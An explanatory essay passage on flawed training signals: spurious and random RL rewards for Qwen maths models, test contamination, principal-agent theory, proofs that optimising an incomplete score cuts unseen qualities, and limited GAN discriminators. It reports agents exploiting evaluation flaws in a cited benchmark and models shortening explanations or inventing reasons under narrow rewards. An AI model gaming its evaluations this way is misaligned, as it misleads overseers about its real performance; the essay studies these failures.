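In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) went further and trained models with judges that ignored correctness or rewarded wrong answers. They mainly studied Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, which they trained with GRPO and tested on the 500 problems of MATH-500. Before training, it solved 49.4 per cent of them.

| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500, in percentage points |
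|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The base model's most common answer out of 64 | 27.1 |
| A wrong answer that had been the base model's most common | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any final answer in the required box | 13.8 |

The model did not change when every answer received a reward of zero, as expected from the argument about ties. But random rewards worked at several settings, even when only one answer in a thousand received a reward.

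Other model families gave very different results. OLMo2 models stayed roughly flat under the spurious rewards and improved substantially only with correct rewards. Llama models usually gained nothing from spurious rewards or got worse.

Shao and colleagues traced much of the Qwen gain to a behaviour learned in pretraining. Before the experiment, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65 per cent of its answers, although it could not run the code. It was right 60.9 per cent of the time with code and 28 per cent without. Training with random rewards eventually raised the share of answers with code to 95.6 per cent. If accuracy with and without code had stayed the same, this change alone would have raised overall accuracy to about 59.5 per cent and accounted for nearly half the gain.

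A test without any training supports this explanation. Starting each answer with "Let's solve this using Python" raised the model's accuracy from 49.4 to 64.4 per cent. The same opening cut the accuracy of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8 to 15.2 per cent. Qwen2.5-7B, a general model from the same family as the maths model, also did worse with code, and nearly all of its gain came from problems on which it stopped using code.

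### How a coin toss can change a model

The tilt explains how a reward for boxed answers could help, since boxed answers may be right more often than others. It can't explain gains from random rewards, because they give every output the same expected score, which makes the base model itself the best generator. Any consistent improvement then has to come from the training method.

Shao and colleagues attribute it to clipping, which limits how far each GRPO update can go. Clipping begins when the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one leaves a set range, typically 0.8 to 1.2. Within that range, random rewards push the token's probability up and down equally. Outside it, clipping removes some of the pushes, and those that remain tend to bring the ratio back. But a token whose probability is already 0.85 can't rise by 20 per cent, because its probability would exceed 1. It can be corrected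 upward but never downward, so common tokens tend to become more common.

Oertell, Zhan and colleagues compared training methods on a Qwen maths model. RLOO and REBEL, which follow the true gradient of the reward, left performance flat under random rewards. GRPO and PPO, an older method with clipping, changed it considerably. GRPO improved the model with one random seed and made it worse with another. In a simple choice between two equally good options, GRPO also drifted towards the one that was more likely at the start.

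Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) dispute the clipping explanation in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, clipping affected at most 0.2 per cent of tokens, and they calculate that the ordinary training term was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. This ratio is weaker evidence than it seems, because under random rewards the ordinary term averages out to about zero, while a small bias from clipping could build up over hundreds of updates. Their training runs are better evidence, because accuracy often rose without clipping and sometimes fell with it. In the experiments by Shao and colleagues, accuracy in runs without clipping rose or fell by chance.

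Chen and colleagues propose that stronger models benefit more from rewards assigned by coin toss because they produce fewer wrong answers that could be rewarded. They measure the expected damage from these random rewards as c(G − c)/G, where c is the number of correct answers in a group of G. For a group of 16, this is 4 when half the answers are right and 1.75 when 14 are. The formula helps to explain why stronger models train more smoothly, but not why they improve, because the expected push towards correct answers under random rewards is zero for every value of c.

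### Reasoning or remembered answers

The gains may also overstate what the model can do, because test problems may have leaked into its pretraining data. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60 per cent of each MATH-500 problem. From that text alone, it completed 54.6 per cent of the problems word for word and answered 53.6 per cent correctly. The figures for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8 and 2.4 per cent. On a benchmark released after the Qwen model, Qwen completed no problems word for word.

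Wu and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems that neither model could have seen. On these, correct rewards improved Qwen steadily, random rewards made training unstable without a reliable gain, and rewards for wrong answers quickly ruined its performance. They also found that the official chat template reduced the base model's accuracy on MATH-500. Much of the apparent gain from training only restored the accuracy the model already had without the template.

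The original experiments also give reason to suspect memory. On the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition whose problems were newer than the models' training data, rewards other than the correct one changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) likewise argues that the training makes Qwen retrieve memorised answers instead of reasoning.

Chen and colleagues object that a distilled Llama model (one trained on the outputs of a stronger model) gained about as much from random rewards as Qwen2.5-Math-7B did. A smaller Qwen maths model, which may also have seen the test, did not gain similarly. But the distilled Llama doesn't settle whether contamination explains the gains, because its base model and its teacher both showed signs of contamination on MATH-500.

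Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, provide better evidence that leaked answers aren't the full explanation. They used newly generated arithmetic word problems and copies of OLMo-2, a 7-billion-parameter model, saved at successive points in its pretraining. At the end of the main stage of pretraining, the model solved 2.5 per cent of the problems. Training with correct rewards added 79.5 points on average, and random rewards added 4.3. Shortly after the start of the next stage, which used more carefully chosen data, the model solved 13.5 per cent, and random rewards added 26.8 points on average.

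That average came mostly from four of the eight runs, which reached between 59.0 and 77.5 per cent. Across 12 saved copies from the later stage, the average change under random rewards ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points and exceeded 10 points for only three. Random rewards could evidently bring out an ability the model already had, but not reliably. A developer who ran several seeds and kept the best would need correct answers to tell which run was best, which would reintroduce the information the rewards lacked.

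Mao and colleagues also trained two of the copies, one from the end of the main stage and one from just after it, on the same answers with the same random rewards. The later copy improved more on average, by 13.7 points compared with 2.9 on one set of answers and by 4.5 compared with 0.6 on the other. Everything else was the same, so the difference must come from the models.

In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced every maths question with random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a maths problem and show the reasoning, accuracy on real problems in the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5 to 68.5 per cent. When they removed the instruction too, accuracy stayed between 14.5 and 23 per cent. They acknowledge that the model may have learned only a more reliable way of producing answers, and leave the exact mechanism to future work.

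*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable rewards, leaves the cause of the gains open because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings. It finds agreement that a model's existing habits can outweigh the reward, and that almost any reward can look useful on a test older than the model. The version of *Spurious Rewards* presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning recommends testing new methods on several model families and including a spurious reward as a control. If a new judge raises scores no more than a random reward does, it may be contributing nothing.

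## Unseen qualities that cost effort are cut

Qualities the judge can't see stay as common as before among outputs with the same score if they take no effort to produce. But many do take effort. Checking facts and writing a clear explanation both take time, and if a generator could use that time to raise its score, optimising the score will push it to do so.

The economics paper *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) examines this problem in human workers, starting with a dispute over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters thought this would make teachers work harder, while opponents thought teachers would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing to drill the basic skills that the tests measured. Factories that pay workers per item face a similar problem, because workers may make more items of lower quality or take less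 care of the machines.

In the simplest version of their model, a worker divides attention between a task the employer can measure and one the employer can't. The worker will happily do a certain amount of work without a bonus and cares only about the total. On a fixed wage, the worker does that amount and is willing to divide it however the employer asks. A bonus for the measured task, however small, makes an hour on that task worth more to the worker than an hour on the other, so the worker gives the unmeasured task no attention.

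Holmstrom and Milgrom apply this to a builder renovating a house. The owner can measure whether the work finishes on time, but not courtesy or attention to detail. If the job is worthless to the owner without those unmeasured qualities, the best contract is a fixed fee with no bonus for punctuality. They also suggest giving the easily measured tasks to one person, with strong incentives, and the rest to another.

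Fast-food chains fit the theory. Franchisees, who run their own restaurants, paid the chain at most 10 per cent of sales and kept the rest, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit incentive based on sales or profit. A franchisee who neglects the restaurant's long-term value bears the loss, but a manager on commission would not. The evidence is only suggestive, since franchisees and managers may differ in other ways.

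### A limited budget and an incomplete score

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, give a more general model of the same problem, with an AI system in place of the worker. It has five parts:

- The state of the world is a list of L numbers, one for each quality the designer cares about. Each quality has a lower bound.
- The designer's utility U rises whenever any quality rises.
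- Resources are limited. A state s is possible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C also rises with every quality.
- The score depends on only some of the qualities, and rises with each of those.
- The system changes the state gradually, and its score approaches the highest possible value.

Their first theorem is that if this process settles at some state, every unseen quality is at its lower bound there. If one were still above its bound, the system could lower it slightly without changing the score and use the freed resources to raise a quality that does count. That would increase the score, so the score wasn't yet at its maximum.

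The proof requires only that giving up the unseen qualities lets the system do more of something that raises its score. The system doesn't have to dislike those qualities or even represent them.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends content. The designer cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. Each of the four must have a lower bound of zero for the example to fit the model, because a large negative value, once squared, uses as much of the 100 as a large positive one.

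The best possible state has every quality at 5, for a total of 20. Suppose the system starts with revenue at 2, engagement at 2, diversity at 6 and well-being at 7, for a total of 17. If the score is revenue plus engagement, it is highest when both are at √50, about 7.07, and the other two are at zero. The total is then 14.1, which is worse than at the start.

The table shows one route to that point. The system first uses up the spare resources, then cuts diversity and well-being in proportion while keeping revenue and engagement equal.

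| Stage | Score (revenue + engagement) | Diversity + well-being | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 4.0 | 13.0 | 17.0 |
| Best point on the route | 10.0 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| Total back to its starting level | 13.8 | 3.2 | 17.0 |
| Highest score | 14.1 | 0 | 14.1 |

At first, optimising the incomplete score works very well, and the total almost reaches its maximum. Gaining the last 0.4 points of score then lowers utility by nearly three points.

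Cutting the unseen qualities to their minimum isn't always worse than doing nothing, because the result also depends on the starting point. If all four qualities had started at 1, the same optimisation would have raised the total from 4 to 14.1.

### How bad it can get

The second theorem in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* gives a condition under which the loss has no limit. The condition is that for every utility level u, the set of all states with C(s) ≤ 0 and utility of at least u, ignoring the lower bounds, is compact. A compact set is closed and doesn't extend forever in any direction. Roughly, anyone who keeps trading some qualities for others must eventually run out of resources or fall below u.

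By the theorem, this condition holds if and only if, for any incomplete score, any unseen quality and any u, utility ends up no higher than u when the lower bound of that quality is low enough.

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth (2026) examines when maximising an incomplete measure does harm. In one example, two qualities, x and y, have utility x + y and are constrained by 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, but the score is x alone. If y can't go below 0, maximising the score brings both x and utility to 4.25. If y can go down to −10, x reaches only 4.32 and utility falls to −5.68. The system gives up ten units of y for 0.07 units of x because y doesn't count towards the score.

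Neth argues that compactness is the wrong condition. It is too weak because it doesn't guarantee harm when the lower bounds are fairly high. In the version with a bound of 0, a system that starts with both qualities at 3 loses utility, but one that starts with both at 2 gains a little. Compactness is also too strong because it excludes every utility function with a lowest possible value, and things can surely go wrong even if there is a limit to how bad they can get.

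Neth proposes a simpler condition. If some unseen quality starts above its minimum, and every possible state with that quality at its minimum is worse than the starting state, then the first theorem implies that an optimisation that settles must leave the designer worse off. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. The recommender that started at 17 doesn't meet it, since a state with no community well-being can still total 17.3. Its utility falls anyway because the score leaves out two qualities.

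Including every quality in the score isn't enough to prevent this kind of loss. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) study scores that rise with every quality but trade them off at the wrong rates. They prove that when the possible states are bounded, some score of this kind leads to an outcome as bad as the worst state in which no quality can rise without another falling. In the recommender example, that state puts everything into one quality and has a total of 10, compared with 14.1 when the score left out two qualities. A score of 2 × revenue² plus the squares of the other three would lead there, although it rewards all four. The theorem shows only that such scores exist, and Cross and colleagues don't estimate how likely training is to produce one.

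### When the generator still cares a little

In these models the generator pursues nothing but the score. A trained language model also has habits from its earlier training, and some of them may serve the target. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, adapt the economists' model to allow for this. Their generator divides a fixed budget of effort among several qualities, with diminishing returns to each. It behaves as if each quality had an effective weight:

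- λr + (1 − λ)w for a quality the judge can see;
- (1 − λ)w for a quality it can't.

Here w is the quality's true importance, r is the weight the judge gives it, and λ, between 0 and 1, is how far the judge's score drives the generator's behaviour. The distortion index is the effective weight divided by w. Every unseen quality has an index of 1 − λ, which is lower than the index of any seen quality.

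Suppose two qualities are equally important, so w = 1 for both, and the judge sees only one, with r = 2. If λ = 0.5, the effective weights are 1.5 for the seen quality and 0.5 for the unseen one. If each quality also equals the square root of the effort spent on it, effort is proportional to the square of the effective weight. The ratio of effort is therefore 2.25 to 0.25, so the seen quality gets 90 per cent of the effort and the unseen one gets 10 per cent, while the best split would be 50 to 50.

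The unseen quality falls by 55 per cent and the seen one rises by 34 per cent, so their sum is 10.6 per cent below its maximum. The unseen quality stays above zero because the generator still gives it some weight and the first bit of effort on it achieves a lot. With λ = 1, the generator would put no effort into it.

Wang and Huang propose calculating the index before a model is released. For many reward models, developers can compute how much the score responds to a small change in each quality, and they can ask experts or users how much each quality matters. Developers would estimate λ by comparing how the model behaves with and without evaluation. But the procedure begins with a list of the qualities that matter, so developers get no warning about a quality that nobody listed.

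### Do more tools mean more unseen qualities?

Wang and Huang also argue that the problem gets worse as AI agents gain tools, such as a web browser or a database. Each tool adds at least one quality to check, which is whether the agent uses it correctly. Pairs of tools add more, such as whether the agent correctly passes one tool's output to the other. The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of tools. If spending on evaluation grows more slowly than that, the share of qualities that the judge covers falls towards zero.

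Suppose that each tool and each pair of tools adds one quality, and that the designers can check five qualities per tool. With ten tools, they can check 50 of the 55 qualities. With 100 tools, they can check only 500 of 5,050, or about 10 per cent.

This conclusion holds only if a fixed fraction of all pairs of tools interact, however many tools there are. Wang and Huang defend this assumption by saying that an agent whose tools never interacted would gain nothing from combining them. But each new tool might interact with only a few others. If no tool interacted with more than six others, 100 tools would form at most 300 interacting pairs, and the designers could check everything.

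The argument also assumes that each quality needs its own share of the evaluation budget. A single test of an agent's final result can fail because of a mistake at any step, so its result can depend on many qualities at once. Wang and Huang reply that a single score gives the agent only one dimension of feedback, however complex the judge. That is true, but the score can still depend on every quality. Their formula lets a single-score reward model weight both accuracy and user satisfaction. Neither quality is then unseen, though the judge may weight them badly, as in the example with squared revenue.

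Finally, Wang and Huang cite their first proposition for the claim that distortion must grow as coverage shrinks, but it proves only that some distortion exists whenever coverage is incomplete. The next table extends the two-quality example to many equally important qualities and shows how far their sum falls below its maximum. In the middle column, the judge gives each quality it sees a weight of 2. In the last column, its total weight stays fixed, so a judge that sees fewer qualities rewards each one more strongly.

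| Share of qualities seen | Loss with a fixed weight on each | Loss with a fixed total weight |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10.6% | 10.6% |
| 25% | 13.4% | 24.4% |
| 10% | 10.6% | 44.5% |
| 1% | 1.9% | 80.3% |

As the judge sees fewer qualities, the effect on the loss depends on how the weights are set. If the weight on each quality is fixed, the loss peaks when the judge sees a quarter of them and then shrinks, because a few modestly rewarded qualities can't draw much effort away from all the others. If the total weight is fixed, the loss keeps growing. The claim about tools therefore needs a further assumption about how strongly the judge rewards the qualities it still sees.

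*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) tested language-model agents on tasks that required tools and found that they exploited flaws in the evaluation more often when tasks were harder or had longer chains of steps. Some models did so only on harder versions of the standard tasks. Simple measures to secure the test environment cut the rate by 5.7 percentage points, a relative fall of 87.7 per cent, without reducing success at the tasks. This evidence is indirect, because longer chains aren't the same as more tools and the results don't show what share of the relevant qualities the judges covered. Wang and Huang suggest a direct test, which would give the same model increasingly large sets of tools and measure the qualities that the judge ignores.

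### Explanations that shrank

*Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes models trained at Meta to decide whether content on the company's platforms broke its rules. The models explained their reasoning and then gave a verdict of true or false. When the reward depended only on whether the verdict was right, the explanations shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50, and many became too brief or empty to explain anything.

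In a separate check, factual accuracy seemed to improve over the same period. Liu and colleagues attribute this largely to the shorter explanations, which contained fewer statements that could be wrong. Models that first learned from worked examples kept the expected structure in their explanations but were more likely to invent plausible reasons for the verdict that had no basis in the rules.

It isn't clear that competition for a budget caused the collapse. The reward didn't directly penalise long explanations, and the researchers used no KL penalty to keep explanations near their original length. They trained with GRPO and changed its reward normalisation to reduce a length-related bias, so the training method may have contributed.

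### When one effort produces both

The main objection to all these models is that seen and unseen qualities often improve together. A pupil who reads more may get better marks and understand the subject better. If so, rewarding marks also improves the unseen understanding.

Holmstrom and Milgrom's model already allows for this. When the employer can measure the first task without error and can't measure the second at all, the best reward for each unit of the first is

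B₁ − d · B₂

B₁ and B₂ are the values of one more unit of the measured and unmeasured tasks, and d is how much of the unmeasured task the worker gives up for each extra unit of the measured one. Suppose B₁ and B₂ are both 1. If each extra unit of measured work displaces half a unit of unmeasured work, the best reward is 0.5. If it displaces a full unit, the best reward is zero. But if measured work makes the unmeasured task easier, so that each extra unit adds half a unit of unmeasured work, d is −0.5 and the best reward is 1.5, which is more than the measured task's own value.

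The experiments at Meta give some support to the objection. Liu and colleagues added a reward for explanations of a suitable length and another for sound reasoning, which a language model could judge against a list of criteria. On one task, the F1 score, which balances false alarms against missed violations, rose from 0.47 to 0.60 for one model and from 0.49 to 0.61 for another. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so the size of the gain is unclear, but better reasoning apparently helped the models reach better verdicts. Rewarding the verdicts alone had not improved their reasoning, which suggests that training a model on one quality doesn't always improve a second quality, even when the second would help with the first.

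The usual reply is that such links last only until the generator finds a more efficient way to raise its score. Suppose an hour of reading adds two points to a pupil's test score and two to their understanding, while an hour of memorising past papers adds three points to the score and nothing to understanding. A prize for high scores will improve both qualities as long as reading is the only way the pupil knows to study. Once the pupil discovers the past papers, they will put more effort into the score and none into understanding. Neth says more generally that a correlation may vanish under optimisation, and that the first theorem offers an explanation. Wang and Huang accept that linked qualities reduce the distortion, but argue that some remains unless every unseen quality is perfectly correlated with something the judge sees.

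How hard the generator optimises matters less than whether there is an easier way to score well. If nothing raised test scores faster than reading, the pupil would go on reading however large the prize. The proof of the first theorem would also fail, because it requires that some of the unseen quality can be traded for more of a seen one. Strong optimisation makes a generator more likely to find an easier method if one exists. A designer who relies on a correlation is therefore betting that none exists, and past data from a weaker generator can't settle the question.

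### Changing the score along the way

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that a designer can avoid the loss by updating the score during optimisation, even if the score never covers more than two qualities at a time. They define a quality's sensitivity as the utility gained from a small increase in it, divided by the resources that increase uses. At each update, the designer builds a score from the most and least sensitive qualities, and the system must hold all the others constant. Any gain in the score is then a gain in utility, and if U and C are smooth and suitably curved, the process converges to the best possible state.

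In the recommender example, the lowest quality is always the most sensitive, so the designer pairs it with the highest and has the system maximise their sum.

| After | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 2 | 6 | 7 | 17 |
| Revenue and well-being | 5.48 | 2 | 6 | 5.48 | 18.95 |
| Engagement and diversity | 5.48 | 4.47 | 4.47 | 5.48 | 19.90 |
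| Revenue and engagement | 5 | 5 | 4.47 | 5.48 | 19.95 |
| Diversity and well-being | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |

Four scores with two qualities each lead to the best state, while a single fixed score with two qualities led to 14.1.

Holding the other qualities constant is hard when nobody can list them all. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider a system that may lower the unseen qualities but wastes nothing, so whatever it takes from them goes into the score. The designer can then improve utility by scoring the most sensitive qualities and updating the score often enough, though the process may stop short of the best state. There is no such guarantee if the system can waste resources, because it might destroy a great deal of an unseen quality for a tiny gain in score. In the worst case, the only safe choice is to switch it off at once.

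Neth objects that the method requires the designer to measure, at some point, every quality and how much it contributes to utility. A designer who could do that might not need an incomplete score in the first place. The objection is weaker where measurement is possible but expensive. For instance, a company might survey community well-being twice a year but be unable to measure it for every recommendation.

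Neth suggests the less demanding approach of optimising the best available score, stopping when things start getting worse, and then looking for a better score. On the route in the first table, a designer who stopped at the right moment would have a total of almost 20. But the designer has to notice the decline, which may be hard if the harm takes time to appear or has other possible causes. Spam filter operators also update their judges repeatedly, but senders adapt at the same time.

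## Limited discriminators in adversarial training

A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a pair of neural networks, a generator and a discriminator, that take turns training. The generator converts a list of random numbers, known as a seed, into an output such as a picture of a face. The discriminator gives each picture a score D(x) between 0 and 1, where a high score means the picture looks real. Ideally, training ends when the discriminator is no more accurate than chance.

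In the original version, which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014, the discriminator tries to maximise the following quantity and the generator tries to minimise it:

E_real[log D(x)] + E_gen[log(1 − D(x))]

If the discriminator could compute any function, its best score for an output x would be P_real(x)/(P_real(x) + P_gen(x)). This is the chance that x is real when real and generated outputs are equally common. The generator would then have to match P_real exactly to reduce the discriminator to guessing. But in practice, a discriminator has a limited number of parameters, so it can compute only some functions.

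Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017), in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)*, define a distance that takes this limit into account. For a class F of discriminators and two distributions μ and ν, it is

d_F(μ, ν) = max over D in F of |E_μ[D(x)] − E_ν[D(x)]|

This distance is the largest difference in average score between real and generated outputs that any discriminator in the class can find. Some GANs minimise it directly, and the original GAN minimises a similar distance that uses logarithms. If the distance is 0.05, a discriminator in the class that calls each output x real with probability D(x) is right at most 52.5 per cent of the time on an equal mixture of the two. Adding discriminators to the class can increase the distance but never reduce it.

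### Matching averages

Suppose the target distribution produces −1 half the time and +1 half the time, and the discriminators are all linear, so D(x) = wx + b, with w and b limited to keep scores between 0 and 1. The difference in average score between the target and the generator is then w times the difference between their means, because b cancels out. A generator that always produces 0 never produces −1 or +1, but it has the same mean as the target, so every linear discriminator gives the two the same average score.

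If the discriminator were a fixed score that rises with x, the generator would learn to make its outputs as large as possible. Retraining prevents this by reversing a linear discriminator's slope once the generator's mean is too high, which pushes the mean back towards zero. But a linear discriminator can enforce only the mean. With pictures, it computes a weighted sum of pixel brightnesses, so a generator could pass by always producing the blurred average of all the real pictures.

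More complex discriminators force the generator to match more of the target's averages. With an x² term, the generator must match the target's average square, which is 1, so always producing 0 no longer works. But a generator that produces 0 three quarters of the time, and −2 and +2 an eighth of the time each, matches the target's mean, average square and average cube, so even a cubic discriminator can't distinguish the two. Distinguishing them takes a fourth-degree term, because the generator's average fourth power is 4 and the target's is 1. If the generator matches all four averages, x² must equal 1 every time, and the generator must reproduce the target exactly.

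### How few outputs can fool a discriminator

Realistic targets are much richer than two points, and a neural network can compute much more than a polynomial of degree four. A generator can still fool it with a limited stock of outputs. Suppose someone draws m outputs from the target and builds a generator that picks one of these m at random each time. Corollary 3.2 in the paper by Arora and colleagues gives a number of outputs that is enough to bring the distance below ε, with high probability, for every discriminator with p parameters. Leaving out constants and a logarithmic factor, the number is

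m ≈ p/ε²

It doesn't depend on how many different outputs the target contains. Like the bracket generator that wrote only repetitions of `()`, this one makes no mistakes but loses nearly all of the target's variety. Researchers call this failure "mode collapse".

For a single discriminator, the average score over m random draws from the target will probably be close to the average over the whole target, as a poll of a few thousand people gives a good estimate for a country. The probability of an error above ε is at most 2e^(−2mε²). For the sample to fool every discriminator in the class, the error must be at most ε for all of them at once. The class is infinite, but discriminators with nearly equal parameters give nearly equal scores, so it is enough to check a finite grid of them.

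For example, suppose a discriminator has ten parameters, each of which can take 1,000 values, so there are 10³⁰ possible discriminators. For ε = 0.05, about 14,900 outputs are enough to fool all of them with 99 per cent probability. With twenty parameters, there would be 10⁶⁰ possible discriminators, but the number of outputs would only rise to about 28,700. Halving ε would quadruple either number of outputs.

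Training the discriminator on more data doesn't remove the problem, because the discriminator still has only p parameters. The generator's outputs also need not come from the training data, so checking for copies of training pictures wouldn't reveal the failure.

The corollary shows that a generator with few outputs can pass, but it doesn't show that training produces one. Gradient descent might not reach such solutions, for reasons nobody has worked out.

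### The birthday test

Arora and Zhang (2017), in *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, looked for the problem in GANs that were then in common use. Nobody can list all the pictures a generator might produce, so they used the birthday paradox. Among 23 people, the chance that two share a birthday is above 50 per cent, even though there are 365 possible birthdays. If a generator has N equally likely outputs, the chance of a repeat among s samples is about 1 − e^(−s²/(2N)), so repeats become likely once s is close to the square root of N.

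The test generates a batch of s pictures, and a program picks out the 20 most similar pairs. A person then checks these pairs for duplicates. Duplicates need not match in every pixel, so the test estimates N, the number of visibly different pictures. If batches of size s often contain duplicates, N is probably no larger than about s².

The main tests used GANs trained on CelebA, a set of more than 200,000 photographs of celebrities. With DCGAN, a standard design, a batch of about 400 faces had at least an even chance of containing a duplicate. Arora and Zhang conclude that DCGAN could produce fewer than 160,000 different faces, less variety than the training data has. The formula above gives a lower figure, about 115,000, for an even chance. In batches of 640 the chance was 90 per cent, which would put the number nearer 89,000. The duplicated faces were not copies of training pictures.

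A model trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories, produced much more varied images in some categories than in others. It took batches of 500 images to find duplicates of aeroplanes, birds, deer or ships, but only 50 for cars or frogs. Duplicates in batches of 50 suggest that the model can produce at most about 2,500 different cars, fewer than the 6,000 in the dataset.

The test can mislead if the outputs aren't equally likely. If a generator produced one picture 10 per cent of the time and never repeated any other, about 61 per cent of batches of 20 would contain a duplicate. Arora and Zhang reply that this much repetition would itself be a failure.

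They also trained DCGANs with discriminators of eight different sizes, the largest about 64 times the smallest, and kept the other settings the same. Their measure of diversity, the square of the batch size at which duplicates became likely, grew almost in proportion to the discriminator's size and then levelled off. This fits the p/ε² result, but they describe the experiment as a crude first test. They suggest diversity levelled off because they widened the discriminators without adding layers.

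The theory also leaves much of the measured shortage unexplained. For a discriminator with a million parameters and ε = 0.1, p/ε² is 100 million, and a generator with that many faces would rarely repeat one in a batch of 400. The corollary gives a number of outputs sufficient to fool the discriminator, but a trained generator may produce far fewer.

Adversarially Learned Inference (ALI) did better. It adds an encoder, a third network trained to recover the seed from a picture, and the discriminator judges pictures and seeds together. Duplicate faces became likely only in batches of about 1,000, which suggests up to a million different faces. But Arora, Risteski and Zhang (2017), in *Theoretical Limitations of Encoder-Decoder GAN architectures*, prove that this objective doesn't rule out mode collapse either, so it can't by itself explain any extra variety ALI produces. In their construction,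 the generator has a limited stock of pictures and stores the seed in a few scattered pixels, where the encoder can read it.

### Why a limited class can help

A larger discriminator could catch more of what small ones miss, but one that could compute any function would cause a different problem. Training uses a finite sample of the target, so this discriminator could learn to recognise the exact training pictures and reject everything else. A generator would then do perfectly by memorising the training set and badly by matching the target exactly.

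*On the Discrimination-Generalization Trade-off in GANs* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) analyses the choice between these two problems. It starts with a small class in which each discriminator is a single neuron that computes max(w·x + b, 0). For outputs in a bounded region, if every discriminator in this class has the same average on two distributions, the distributions are identical. This is because every weighted sum of neurons then also has the same average on both, and such sums can approximate any continuous function. In the two-point example, the neuron max(x, 0) averages 0.5 on the target, 0 on the generator that always produces 0, and 0.25 on the generator that the cubic discriminators could not distinguish from the target.

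This is consistent with the result on limited stocks of outputs, which concerns distances that are small but not zero. Training never brings the distance to exactly zero, and a large difference can remain when the distance is small. Zhang and colleagues compare the single-neuron distance with a much stricter one that uses every bounded function whose value changes gradually. Ignoring constants and logarithms, their bound on the stricter distance is the single-neuron distance raised to the power 2/(k+3), where k is the number of dimensions of the output. In one dimension, a single-neuron distance of 0.0001 guarantees that the stricter distance is at most about 0.01. In 97 dimensions, the limit rises to 0.83, which is almost no guarantee. Even a small picture has thousands of dimensions.

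A small class of discriminators needs less data, however. If a generator minimises the single-neuron distance to m training examples, then with 95 per cent probability its distance from the real target is at most 12.6/√m above the lowest that any available generator could reach. About 16,000 examples are enough to limit this excess to 0.1, for any number of dimensions and any size of generator. When training reduces the distance on the sample, the distance from the real target also falls, to within that margin.

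The guarantee covers only the differences that the discriminator class can detect. A school that marks only spelling can estimate a pupil's spelling from a few pages, but not the pupil's reasoning. For the stricter distance, the same bound shrinks so slowly that halving it in ten dimensions takes about 8,000 times as much data. Zhang and colleagues point out that training directly on the stricter distance would give a similar rate, so the rate is slow because the goal is difficult.

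### Fooling every efficient test

Chen, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Minimax Optimality (Probably) Doesn't Imply Distribution Learning for GANs*, argue that even with unlimited data, using the largest discriminator anyone could feasibly run probably wouldn't guarantee that the generator learns the target. Their result concerns discriminators of polynomial size, whose size grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the output. In the theory of computation, this is the usual dividing line between feasible and infeasible.

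The idea comes from cryptography. A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random seed into a longer string that no efficient test can tell from a truly random one. Encryption systems depend on these generators because long random keys are inconvenient to share. In a local pseudorandom generator, each output bit depends on only a fixed number of seed bits, however long the seed is. Nobody has proved that local pseudorandom generators exist, but cryptographers widely believe they do, and candidates have withstood several broad families of attack.

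Suppose the target is the uniform distribution over all 2²⁰⁰ strings of 200 bits. A generator that starts from a 50-bit seed can produce at most 2⁵⁰ of them, or one in 2¹⁵⁰, so it misses almost the whole target. But if the generator is pseudorandom, no efficient discriminator can detect this from its outputs. Each output bit needs only a simple calculation on a few seed bits, so a small neural network can implement the generator.

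Chen and colleagues prove that, if local pseudorandom generators exist, a generator with a fixed number of layers can fool discriminators of any polynomial size and depth while staying far from the target in Wasserstein distance. This distance is d_F for the class of all functions whose value changes by at most one for each unit of distance between outputs. The result covers a wide range of targets, including continuous ones. It holds even if the discriminator has unlimited data and training finds the best one possible, so better optimisation alone would not solve the problem.

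They also tested cryptographer Oded Goldreich's candidate pseudorandom generator, which expands 50 seed bits into 200 output bits. Each output bit is the XOR of three randomly chosen seed bits and the AND of two others. They trained four discriminators, with one to four hidden layers of 200 units, to tell the outputs from random strings. On new data, all four did slightly worse than a constant score of one half would have. Ordinary training didn't find a test that worked, but the researchers acknowledge that this can't show that none exists. The networks were also small.

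The theorem concerns a deliberately constructed generator, and Chen and colleagues think ordinary GAN training is quite unlikely to produce one. Their more basic reply to their own result is that if no efficient algorithm can tell the generator from the target, its outputs should be good enough for people and for any practical use, since those uses presumably run efficiently too. On this view, Wasserstein distance is too strict, and a better measure would count only the differences that someone could feasibly detect.

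The reply is convincing for outputs that pass every efficient test. A simulation that needs random numbers works just as well with good pseudorandom ones, although only a tiny fraction of all possible strings can ever appear. But passing one discriminator is much weaker than passing every efficient test, so the reply doesn't apply to the GANs in the birthday test. They had trained against a discriminator, yet a person comparing the closest pairs from a few hundred generated faces, which is an efficient test, still found duplicates.

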